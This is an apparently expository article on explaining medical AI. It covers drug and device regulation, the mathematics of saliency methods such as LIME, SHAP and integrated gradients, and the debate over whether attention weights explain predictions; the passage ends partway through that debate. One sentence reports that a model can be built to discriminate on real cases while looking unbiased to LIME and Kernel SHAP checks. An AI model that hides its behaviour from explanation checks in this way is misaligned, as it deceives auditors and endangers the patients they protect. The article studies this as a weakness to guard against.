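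The European Medicines Agency adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. It gives non-binding advice to companies that develop and sell medicines, and covers both trials and drug-safety work. The agency would accept a model that people cannot interpret if the developer shows that more transparent models performed poorly, and it encourages the use of explanation methods with such models. In January 2026, the agency and the FDA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which are also non-binding. They call for plain-language information about a model's performance and limits.

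Draft Annex 22 is more specific. The European Commission published it for consultation in July 2025 as an addition to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines, and it would bind manufacturers. It names LIME, SHAP and heat maps as ways to show which features contributed to a classification, such as the rejection of a vial. During testing, manufacturers would have to record these features and check that the model relies on appropriate ones. They would also have to log the model's confidence score for each result, and consider having it return "undecided" when the score is low. The draft would keep language models out of critical manufacturing tasks. It does not cover hospital software or the processing of side-effect reports.

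A 2025 report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) covers AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. The experts behind it, who came from regulators, companies and universities, recommend human oversight in proportion to risk and treat explainability as one part of transparency. CIOMS cannot enforce this advice, but drug-safety departments often follow its reports.

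### A tool that suggests stopping a drug

Suppose a neural network in a hospital's record system reads an older patient's notes from the past year. It displays "Consider stopping amitriptyline" and highlights the words "confused overnight" in a nurse's note. Amitriptyline is an antidepressant that can cause confusion.

In the United States, the tool could qualify for the Cures Act exemption because it reads notes rather than images, advises a doctor, and informs a decision that can wait until the ward round. The single recommendation would be a problem, because FDA generally regards a specific treatment instruction as more than support for a professional's judgement. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But in this case a doctor might reasonably lower the dose, choose another drug or look for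 an infection, so the maker would be safer listing those options. The maker would also have to identify the notes the tool had used, describe the training data and show the key variables behind the suggestion.

A simpler program would qualify for exemption more easily. FDA's examples of exempt software include alerts that compare a patient's drugs with the approved labelling to find dangerous interactions. The doctor can check the alert against the label without knowing how the program works, much as a medical coder can check a highlighted diagnosis. But the doctor has no such document for checking a pattern that a network learned from thousands of notes.

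Small differences in purpose can change whether FDA exempts software. FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. But software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific instruction for an urgent decision.

If the developer of the record system supplied the amitriptyline tool, the doctor could also look up its source attributes while HTI-1 remains in force. These might show that the training data contained few patients over 80, but they would not show why the tool had picked out this patient.

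In the European Union, the tool would probably be a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, its provider would have to give the hospital instructions for interpreting its output, and the doctor would have to be able to override it. The patient would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III covers emergency triage but not suggesting changes to medication. This difference is hard to justify from the patient's point of view, since stopping a drug can do as much harm as waiting too long in an emergency department.

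Data protection law would help the patient only if the doctor's part in the decision were a formality. In that case, the hospital might have to explain that the tool would not have made the suggestion without the nurse's remark about confusion. The medicines rules would not apply to the hospital, but they would matter if the drug's manufacturer used a similar network to sort side-effect reports or produce evidence for a regulator.

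### Would a false explanation break any of these rules?

Suppose the highlight is wrong, and the network responded instead to the heading "Falls clinic" because doctors at that clinic often stopped amitriptyline for the patients in its training data. The explanation would be intelligible and medically sensible, but unfaithful.

On a literal reading, the maker has not met FDA's expectations, because "confused overnight" was not a variable that influenced the recommendation. But FDA does not recommend any check that would expose the problem. It mentions usability testing, which some developers may need to carry out. Such testing could show that doctors understand the highlight and feel able to judge the suggestion, and the false highlight would probably pass.

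The AI Act has a similar gap. Article 14 is meant to help people interpret the output "correctly", which a doctor misled by the highlight has not done. Yet neither that article nor Article 13 sets a standard of accuracy for interpretation tools. Article 86 concerns the system's role in the decision, which the hospital could describe truthfully without knowing about the heading. Draft Annex 22 comes closer to the concern because it would require manufacturers to check that a model relies on appropriate features, but they would do so with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which can themselves be unfaithful.

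The Court of Justice's ruling is the strongest candidate for a rule that explanations must match what the system did. However clear an explanation is, it fails to describe the procedure "actually applied" if the system followed a different one. The Court also proposed explaining how changed data would affect the result, which can be tested. The hospital could delete "confused overnight", run the network again and see whether its suggestion disappears. But the Court did not require that form of explanation or say how anyone should verify one. It also ruled that a complete description of the calculation would be too complex, so explanations have to simplify, and the ruling does not settle how much a company may leave out before an explanation becomes false.

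A regulator that wanted faithful explanations could require developers to report ablation results for the words a tool highlights. None of these texts does.

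## How do saliency methods score the words in a note?

Saliency methods score each word in a note by comparing the note with versions of it in which some words are missing or weaker. They use different comparisons, so the same word can score 4 with one method and 2 with another, even when both calculations are correct.

In the formulas below, x is the note and f(x) is the network's raw score, z, for one ICD code. The network converts z into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a z of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12.

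### Leave-one-out and gradients

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. A program deletes one word, runs the network again and records how far the output falls:

score of a word = f(x) − f(x without the word)

The score shows how much the output depends on a word when the rest of the note stays the same. A negative score means the word lowered the output. Deleting "insulin" and then the template phrase from the diabetes clinic's note was an informal use of the same method.

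Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs by calculating how fast the output changes as each input number changes. This rate is the gradient. Chaszczewicz (2023) explains in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that one run forward through the network and one run backward give the gradients for the whole input. Each word enters the network as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector, whose length can serve as the word's score. This score measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word. No real edit to a note is that small, so a high score does not mean that deleting the word would change the output much.

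Input times gradient comes closer to a deletion. It multiplies each number e in the word's vector by its gradient and adds up the results:

score of a word = sum of e × ∂f/∂e

Input times gradient estimates how far the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. The estimate is exact in a linear model, where the slope is constant, but can be badly wrong in a deep network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Input times gradient therefore gives the feature a score of 0.034, even though it produced the entire output.

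Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, corrects this by averaging the slope over a path. The path runs straight from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, to the real note. If b is the baseline's value for the number e, then

score of e = (e − b) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂e at a fraction α of the way from baseline to note) dα

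and a word's score is the sum over the numbers in its vector. The scores of all the words add up to f(x) minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In Sarpong and Commey's example, the feature now gets the full 0.993. Integrated gradients thus divides up the whole difference between the note and the baseline, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of one deletion at a time.

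### LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes thousands of damaged copies of the note, each lacking a random selection of words, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the words that remain. The fitted weights w are the scores, and LIME chooses them to minimise

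sum over copies c of π(c) × (f(c) − w·c)² + a penalty for complexity

In the product w·c, c is a list of 1s and 0s that marks which words the copy keeps. The factor π(c) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. LIME scores therefore describe the simple model, one that adds up word scores, that best matches the network's output on notes similar to this one. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on header words such as "Posting", much as the diabetes network relied on its template phrase.

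"Similar to this one" is a loose notion, though. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the standard program is equally likely to remove any number of distinct words, from one to all of them, so the average copy loses about half its vocabulary. By their formula, a copy missing half its distinct words still has about half the weight of an intact one. A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, changing the bandwidth turned the score for the word "came" from negative to positive.

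Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine an empty note to which the words return one by one in random order. Each word gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its score is its average credit over all possible orders:

score of a word = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with the word) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of words, S runs over every set of the other words, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before the word being scored.

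Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores, plus a constant for the starting point, add up to the output. A word missing from the input scores zero. If the network changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, its score does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so Kernel SHAP estimates them with LIME's regression but a different π. A copy that keeps s of the n words has the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n.

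### Two toy networks

The differences are easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. Let x1 and x2 equal 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. Suppose a network flags a possible drug reaction only if a note contains both "rash" (x1) and "amoxicillin" (x2):

z = −2 + 4·x1·x2

With both words present, z is 2. With one or neither, it is −2.

Deleting "rash" lowers z from 2 to −2, so its leave-one-out score is 4, and "amoxicillin" scores 4 for the same reason. The gradient for "rash" is 4·x2 = 4, and multiplying it by x1 = 1 gives an input-times-gradient score of 4, the same as for "amoxicillin". Each method's scores therefore add up to 8, although the two words together raise z by only 4.

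The Shapley value averages a word's effect on z over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding "rash" first leaves z unchanged, and adding it second raises z by 4, so its Shapley value is 2. The same holds for "amoxicillin". Integrated gradients increases both words together from a baseline of 0 to 1. When both are at α, the slope of z with respect to either word is 4α, which averages 2 over the path. Both methods therefore give each word 2, and the scores correctly add up to 4.

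The scores of 4 are not errors, since deleting either word really does remove the whole effect. They just cannot be read as shares.

Now suppose another network assigns a diabetes code if a note contains either "diabetic" (x1) or "metformin" (x2), a common diabetes drug:

z = −2 + 4·(x1 + x2 − x1·x2)

With both words present, z is again 2. Deleting either "diabetic" or "metformin" changes nothing because the other word is enough, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. The gradient for "diabetic" is 4·(1 − x2), which is also 0, so input times gradient gives 0 as well. Neither method highlights anything, although these are the only two words that affect the network.

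Shapley values credit 4 to whichever word is added first and 0 to the other, so each word's score averages 2 across the two orders. Integrated gradients also gives each word 2, because the slope, 4·(1 − α), averages 2 as α goes from 0 to 1.

LIME's scores depend on π. If π weights all four possible versions of the note equally, LIME gives each word a score of 2 in both networks. As π concentrates on versions close to the full note, the scores approach those of leave-one-out, which are 4 in the drug-reaction network and 0 in the diabetes network. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use similar toy models to show that the way a network combines words also limits the scores an explanation can get on common tests of faithfulness.

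### Records that repeat themselves

The kind of redundancy in the diabetes network is common in medical records, because clinicians copy text from earlier notes and the same fact often appears in several forms. *The Anatomy of Evidence* examines MIMIC records in which two teams of professional coders marked evidence spans. One team marked only enough to justify each code and averaged 11.3 spans per document, while the other marked all the evidence it could find and averaged 31.4. The teams also followed different coding rules and did not cover all the same documents, so repetition may not explain the whole gap.

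A patient's diabetes might appear in the history, the drug list, the blood results and the discharge plan. If any one of these is enough for the network, leave-one-out will give all four a score near 0. A phrase that occurs once and adds only 0.3 to z would then rank first. Someone checking the network would conclude that it had ignored the diabetes and relied on the phrase, when it had relied mostly on the diabetes.

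Shapley values shrink in this case rather than vanish. If ten interchangeable mentions of diabetes together add 4 to z, each gets 0.4. A template phrase that adds 1 by itself would then get the strongest highlight, although the diabetes mentions add four times as much in total. Adding up the scores for related mentions solves this, provided somebody knows which mentions belong together.

LIME's standard program for text removes every copy of a word at once. This helps with pasted paragraphs, but not with related words such as "diabetic" and "metformin". It also gives a single score to mentions that should be scored separately, such as "pain" in a note that says "denies chest pain" and later "abdominal pain since Tuesday". Other methods can score each occurrence separately. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that detects dementia from transcripts, and the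 same word gets different scores depending on its position and the words around it.

### What is an absent word, and what does it cost to find out?

For a note of 2,000 words and a single code, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What stands in for an absent word | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A gap, or a neutral mask token | 2,001 |
| Gradient | Nothing, since no word disappears | 1 forward and 1 backward |
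| Input times gradient | A vector of zeros, estimated from the slope at the note | 1 forward and 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline, usually vectors of zeros | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| LIME | A gap wherever the word occurs | 5,000 by default |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | An average over other possible words, or a fixed substitute | 2^2000 for exact values, about 2,000 for each random order in an estimate |

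Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a 2,000-word note, because the calculation covers 2^2000 subsets of words, a number with 603 digits. Even an estimate from 100 random orders of the words takes about 200,000 model runs. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and use more steps if it is too far off.

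LIME's 5,000 copies are probably too few for a discharge summary. Mardaoui and Garreau worked with documents that had a few dozen distinct words, and a long summary has hundreds. They proved that the scores stabilize with enough copies, but the number of copies in their guarantee grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by more than 500. LIME may need far fewer copies in practice, but two runs on a long note may still highlight different words.

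But leave-one-out can take fewer runs than integrated gradients if the hospital wants explanations for many codes. A network like CAML scores every code in a single run, so 2,001 runs give leave-one-out scores for all 8,922 codes. Gradient methods need a separate backward run for each code. For the 16 or so codes on a typical summary, integrated gradients with 300 steps would take 4,800 backward runs.

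Each substitute for an absent word also has its own difficulties. An all-zero vector does not represent any word, so a network never receives one from a real note. Sundararajan and colleagues defend its use by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes zero a natural choice for a word with no importance. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues used the mask token that BERT-type models are trained with, but GPT-2 has no such token, so they had to use its end-of-text marker instead.

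SHAP can treat a word as absent in two ways, which can give different answers. Lundberg and Lee define the output without a word as the average output given the words that remain. To estimate this properly, a program would fill each gap with words that fit the context. In "type 2 diabetes, on ___", those would mostly be other diabetes drugs, and the network's output would hardly change. Most software ignores the context and fills the gap with a random word, which may change the output a lot. Words in a sentence are never independent, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

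### Pieces, negation and chunks

Many networks split rare words into pieces, and drug names are often rare. A network might receive "amoxicillin" as three pieces, each of which gets its own score. Adding these scores works well for integrated gradients, because the scores for the whole note still sum to the change in output. Using only the highest piece's score does not preserve that sum and can change which word ranks first. Deleting one piece at a time is worse, because it leaves a misspelled drug name in the note instead of removing the drug.

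The several hundred numbers in each vector raise the same problem. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) adds them up, so a score can be positive or negative. It also gives a laboratory test and its result a joint score, which is sensible because "potassium" means little without the value. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) introduced AttInGrad for medical coding. This method multiplies the length of the input-times-gradient vector by an attention weight. A length cannot be negative, so a word that counted against the code can be highlighted as brightly as one that supported it.

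Negation makes even correct scores hard to read. Suppose a network assigns a chest pain code when a note mentions chest pain (x1) unless the word "denies" (x2) comes before it:

z = −2 + 4·x1·(1 − x2)

For "denies chest pain", z is −2, so the network has handled the negation correctly. Leave-one-out gives 0 to "chest pain" and −4 to "denies". Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero give 2 to "chest pain" and −2 to "denies". A display that shows only positive scores would highlight "chest pain", and a doctor would reasonably assume that the network had missed the negation. The display should at least show negative scores too. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration of a flu prediction, "no fatigue" is a single item of evidence against flu. This avoids the problem, but somebody must first decide which words to keep together.

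Deleting "denies" also reverses the meaning of the sentence, and other deletions leave text with no meaning. If a network's output drops when half the words in a note are removed, the missing words may have mattered, or the network may behave erratically on text unlike its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to testing by deletion, and it applies most to LIME and SHAP because they remove many words at once. Sarpong and Commey describe how a model can be built to exploit this weakness, discriminating on real cases but giving unbiased outputs on the odd inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP produce. Filling the gaps with text from a language model makes the notes more natural, but the explanation then also depends on that second model.

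Long notes add a further complication because many BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens. A 2,000-word note has to be split into four or more chunks, and the system must combine their results. If it keeps only the highest chunk score, leave-one-out can give low scores to evidence that appears in two chunks, as with "diabetic" and "metformin", because either chunk can keep the score high without the other. Gradients are also zero for every word outside the highest-scoring chunk. If the system averages the chunk scores instead, each word's score gets smaller as the note gets longer. A chunk boundary can also separate "denies" from "chest pain". Deleting an early word shifts all the later text and changes which words the boundaries separate, but replacing the word with a mask token avoids this.

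### Large language models

Large language models can usually read a whole note at once, but they write text instead of giving each code a score, so a developer has to choose a number to explain. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to label a case HIGH or LOW risk. It adds up the probabilities of the different ways of writing each label and takes the log-odds of HIGH against LOW. It then multiplies the gradients of this value by the model's internal activity at each token and layer, a variant of input times gradient. A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards HIGH.

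The maps in that work leave out the standard chat formatting around the prompt, although the model still received it as input. *Behind the [MASK]* also removes its prompt tokens before summarising the scores. Leaving out these tokens makes the results easier to read, but it would hide a model's reliance on the wording of the prompt.

For a longer answer, the number can be the log-probability that the model would write exactly that answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which aims to reduce the computation leave-one-out needs, uses this as an example. Done directly, leave-one-out takes one run for every token in the prompt, which for the average Stanford chart would mean more than 400,000 runs of a very large model.

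Their method assumes stability, meaning that the joint effects of weakening several words shrink quickly as more words are combined. Under this assumption, the number of runs needed is proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and does not depend on the length of the prompt. The method weakens all the words by random amounts and calculates how the gradient changes in that direction. It combines many such measurements into an estimate for each word, and measures a few difficult words directly. Liaw and colleagues proved that no method of this general kind can do fundamentally better. They tested theirs on a simple retrieval task with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and found behaviour consistent with stability, though clinical notes would be a harder test.

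SHAP still requires a lot of computation for language models. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies it to models that read financial text, lists this as a notable limitation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHAP with integrated gradients and an attention method, but uses it mainly qualitatively because of practical constraints. Scoring larger units reduces the computation. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) gives the example of grouping a 200-token input into eight parts, which reduces the number of combinations from 2^200 to 256. A discharge summary could naturally be grouped by section, but the scores could then show only that the drug list mattered, not which drug in it did.

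Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, while gradient methods need its internal values, such as its weights. A hospital that rents a model from a company often cannot get these values, and may also be unable to get the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes. Without those probabilities, the hospital can only compare written answers, which may vary from run to run even when the note stays the same.

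### Why the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the typical rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

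The toy networks suggest that much of this disagreement is harmless. Leave-one-out gives "diabetic" a score of 0 because the network would still assign the code without the word, while Shapley values give it 2 because it deserves half the credit for the code, and both are correct. An editor who wants to know whether correcting one outdated sentence would change the code needs leave-one-out. Shapley values or integrated gradients are better for a coder who wants to see all the evidence, since leave-one-out could highlight nothing.

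Two people who use the same method can also disagree because they chose different baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline. In the diabetes network, suppose the baseline is a typical note from a clinic where every patient takes metformin. The baseline already has a z of 2, so "diabetic" gets a score of 0. That score is right for someone asking what distinguishes this patient from others at the clinic, but not for someone asking why the patient has the code at all.

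Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree, although they agreed in both toy networks. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the number that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". A compromise looks unlikely, because a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey discuss, shows that no method can have every property in a short list of reasonable ones.

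Some disagreements reveal a fault. If LIME highlights different words when run twice on the same note with the same settings, it has used too few altered copies of the note. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same output and units of text, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent words, and then measuring the sampling error. We can learn much about the network only from disagreements that remain after these checks.

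Agreement between methods is also weak evidence. Chaszczewicz notes that judging one method by how well it matches another assumes that the other is nearly ideal. Leave-one-out and input times gradient agree perfectly on the diabetes network, but it would be wrong to conclude from their zeros that the network ignored both words.

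## Do attention weights show why a model made its prediction?

Unlike saliency scores, attention weights take no extra computation, because the network already calculates them to produce its output. Every position in the text has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and a program can shade each word by its weight. This convenience may be why attention was the most common form of explanation in Huang and colleagues' survey. But a position's effect on the output depends on the network's representation of that position as well as on the weight.

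### CAML and its physician

Mullenbach and colleagues assumed that the evidence for an ICD code is in a short snippet somewhere in the discharge summary, and that the relevant snippet differs between codes. They therefore designed CAML to give each code its own attention weights.

CAML first turns the ten words around each position n into a vector of 50 numbers, the hidden state h_n. For each code it has learned a vector u, and the product u·h_n is large where the text looks relevant to that code. It then calculates

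α_n = exp(u·h_n) / sum over all positions m of exp(u·h_m)

d = sum over n of α_n × h_n

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β·d + b

The first formula, the softmax, turns the products into positive weights that add up to 1. The second takes the weighted average of the hidden states. The third compares this average with another learned vector, β, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability.

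Because the step from d to z is linear, z splits exactly into one part for each position:

z = b + sum over n of α_n × (β·h_n)

A highlight based on attention shows only α_n. The other factor, β·h_n, can be large, close to zero or negative. For example, CAML could give "denies chest pain" a high weight because the phrase bears on the chest pain code, but the phrase could then lower that code's score. *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) distinguishes how much a model reads from an item, which the weight indicates, from how strongly the item supports the prediction.

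Attention made the network more accurate. CAML's F1 score over all codes was 0.54, compared with 0.42 for a plain convolutional network that kept only each feature's highest value across the summary.

Mullenbach and colleagues tested whether the weights also made good explanations by showing a physician four snippets for each of 100 predicted codes. Each snippet consisted of the four words that a method ranked highest, with five words of context on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code, without knowing which method had produced it.

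| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Matching words to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

The matching program had an advantage, since the researchers left out cases where nothing in the summary resembled the description (about 12% of all summary-code pairs). The program never looks at the network, so its snippets cannot show how the network works, yet the physician liked them about as much as CAML's. Even allowing for the program's advantage, this result shows that the test measured plausibility, meaning whether the physician thought a piece of text justified a code.

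Logistic regression is a linear model whose weights are its explanation, so its snippets are probably the most faithful of the four to their own model, but they still scored below CAML's. For the code "systolic heart failure, unspecified", the physician rated the logistic regression snippet, which mentions "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative and rejected CAML's, which describes a leaking mitral valve. CAML may have relied on the valve description, but the physician had no way of knowing whether it did.

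### Do the weights agree with other measures?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) list CAML among the works that treat attention as an explanation, and they test that assumption. Three of their datasets were medical. One contained tweets that experts had marked for adverse drug reactions. The other two contained MIMIC discharge summaries, which a network had to classify by whether they had a diabetes code in one dataset, and as acute or chronic anemia in the other.

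Their main network was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with a single attention layer over its hidden states. For comparison, they built a much simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours.

If attention weights measure importance, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do. Jain and Wallace measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset.

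| Dataset | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.81 |

The modest figures for the LSTM don't by themselves show that attention fails to explain its predictions. Leave-one-out can overlook redundant words, as it did in the toy diabetes network, so an attention weight that disagrees with it may be the better guide. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard these measures as the truth. They also concede that the hundreds of irrelevant words in a long summary could lower τ even if the methods agreed about the few words that matter.

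Irrelevant words should affect the simple network just as much, yet its correlations are far higher. Gradients and leave-one-out also agree with each other better than attention does with either, by 0.2 or more on average. Something in the LSTM itself seems to weaken the link between a word's attention weight and its importance.

### Can different weights give the same output?

Jain and Wallace's other test replaces the attention weights and keeps the hidden states fixed. If the prediction depends on the network attending to certain words, making it attend to other words should change the prediction.

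"Attention is not Explanation" first shuffled the attention weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. It then searched for the most different set of weights that kept the output within 0.01 of the original. It measured the difference between two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 when no position has weight in both.

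In one film review, the original attention weights were mainly on "waste", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The search moved the attention to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be mainly responsible. They found many texts like this one in every dataset, and the divergence between the original and new weights was often close to its maximum.

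The diabetes summaries were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternatives similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes and that the score drops sharply without enough attention on them. When the network predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave much the same output, as one would expect, since a summary with no sign of diabetes gets a low score wherever the attention falls.

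Jain and Wallace call the diabetes result an exception to the rule, and it is one across their datasets. It may be less exceptional in a coding office, because coders see highlights only for the codes that a network suggests, and the diabetes weights were hard to replace in those cases.

### Predictions from clinical notes

Predicting what will happen to a patient differs because the evidence may be spread over many notes. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the tests on five such tasks. Three used MIMIC notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. The other two predicted complications after hip and knee surgery from the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

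The correlations between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple network. In a large majority of cases, the researchers could change the attention weights without changing the prediction.

The researchers also replaced the trained LSTM's attention weights with ones computed from the sizes of logistic regression's word weights. The table gives each version's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not.

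| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | LSTM with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention raised the LSTM's AUC by about 0.1, but this only brought it level with logistic regression, which counts words and ignores their order. The gain does not show that the weights have found the reasons for the outcome. The swapped weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet in four of the five tasks the AUC fell by at most 0.03 or rose (last column). The network seems to need weights that favour informative words, but several quite different sets will do, and a display of the learned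 set would present only one of them as the reason.

### What mixing does to the weights

Jain and Wallace suspected that the hidden states cause the problem. An attention weight applies to a hidden state, but the display highlights the word at that position, and in a recurrent network the hidden state can be very different from the word.

A simple example is the note "Metformin taken daily", with each hidden state reduced to a single number. In a network that processes each word alone, the states might be 3.00, 0.00 and 0.00, because only "metformin" is relevant to diabetes. Attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then give a weighted average of 2.40. Moving the attention to "daily", with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, reduces the average to 0.30, so the weights strongly affect the result in this network.

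An LSTM carries a memory of "metformin" forward to "taken" and "daily", and its backward pass carries information the other way. After enough mixing the three states might be 1.00, 0.98 and 1.02. The two sets of weights now give

0.8 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 1.02 = 1.000

0.1 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 1.02 = 1.014

No choice of weights could push the average below 0.98 or above 1.02. The attention has moved from the first word to the last, but the output has barely changed because all three positions hold nearly the same information.

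A highlight on "daily" therefore marks the position the network took its information from, but it misleads readers, who assume the information is about that word. CAML mixes only ten words at a time, so its highlights at least point to the right part of the text. However, Jain and colleagues could usually find alternative weights for convolutional networks as well.

### The reply

Sarah Wiegreffe, who had worked on CAML, and Yuval Pinter responded in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights.

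A trained network computes its attention weights with a component that was trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace removed this component and substituted weights from random shuffling or from a separate search for each text, so there may be no network that would produce them. A diabetes summary averages 1,858 words, which gave the search 1,858 weights to adjust and only one output to keep unchanged, so it would be surprising if the search failed.

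Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention offers one possible explanation, which the existence of another does not make false. This is persuasive when the alternative is also a good explanation. For example, a summary may support a diabetes code in both the history and the drug list, so attention weights that highlight the history are not misleading. The argument is less persuasive when the alternative weights highlight an uninformative word such as "was".

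They then proposed four tests of their own. They left out the drug-reaction tweets because some were no longer available, but kept both MIMIC datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the network needs attention at all by freezing all the attention weights at the same value. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. It hardly changed on two tasks with news texts, so they dropped those tasks. If a network does as well with equal weights, the fact that other weights also work is no evidence for or against attention as an explanation.

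They also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights varied widely between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights less striking. The variation is still awkward for a hospital, because a retrained model may highlight different words in the same note. Both sets of highlights could be faithful, each to its own network, but a doctor would find that hard to believe.

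The third test passes the LSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. On diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. On anemia, the scores were 0.873, 0.920 and 0.931. So the LSTM's attention does pick out words that are informative on their own, even though the LSTM mixes information across words. This is good evidence that the weights are useful, but weaker evidence that they faithfully explain the LSTM's predictions, because the test measures how well a different network predicts with them.

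For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter built the adversary that they thought Jain and Wallace should have built. They trained a complete second network to minimise

difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention weights

where both differences are measured against the original network, and a larger λ puts more pressure on the attention. The adversary had to produce its weights in the ordinary way, with one set of parameters for all the summaries.

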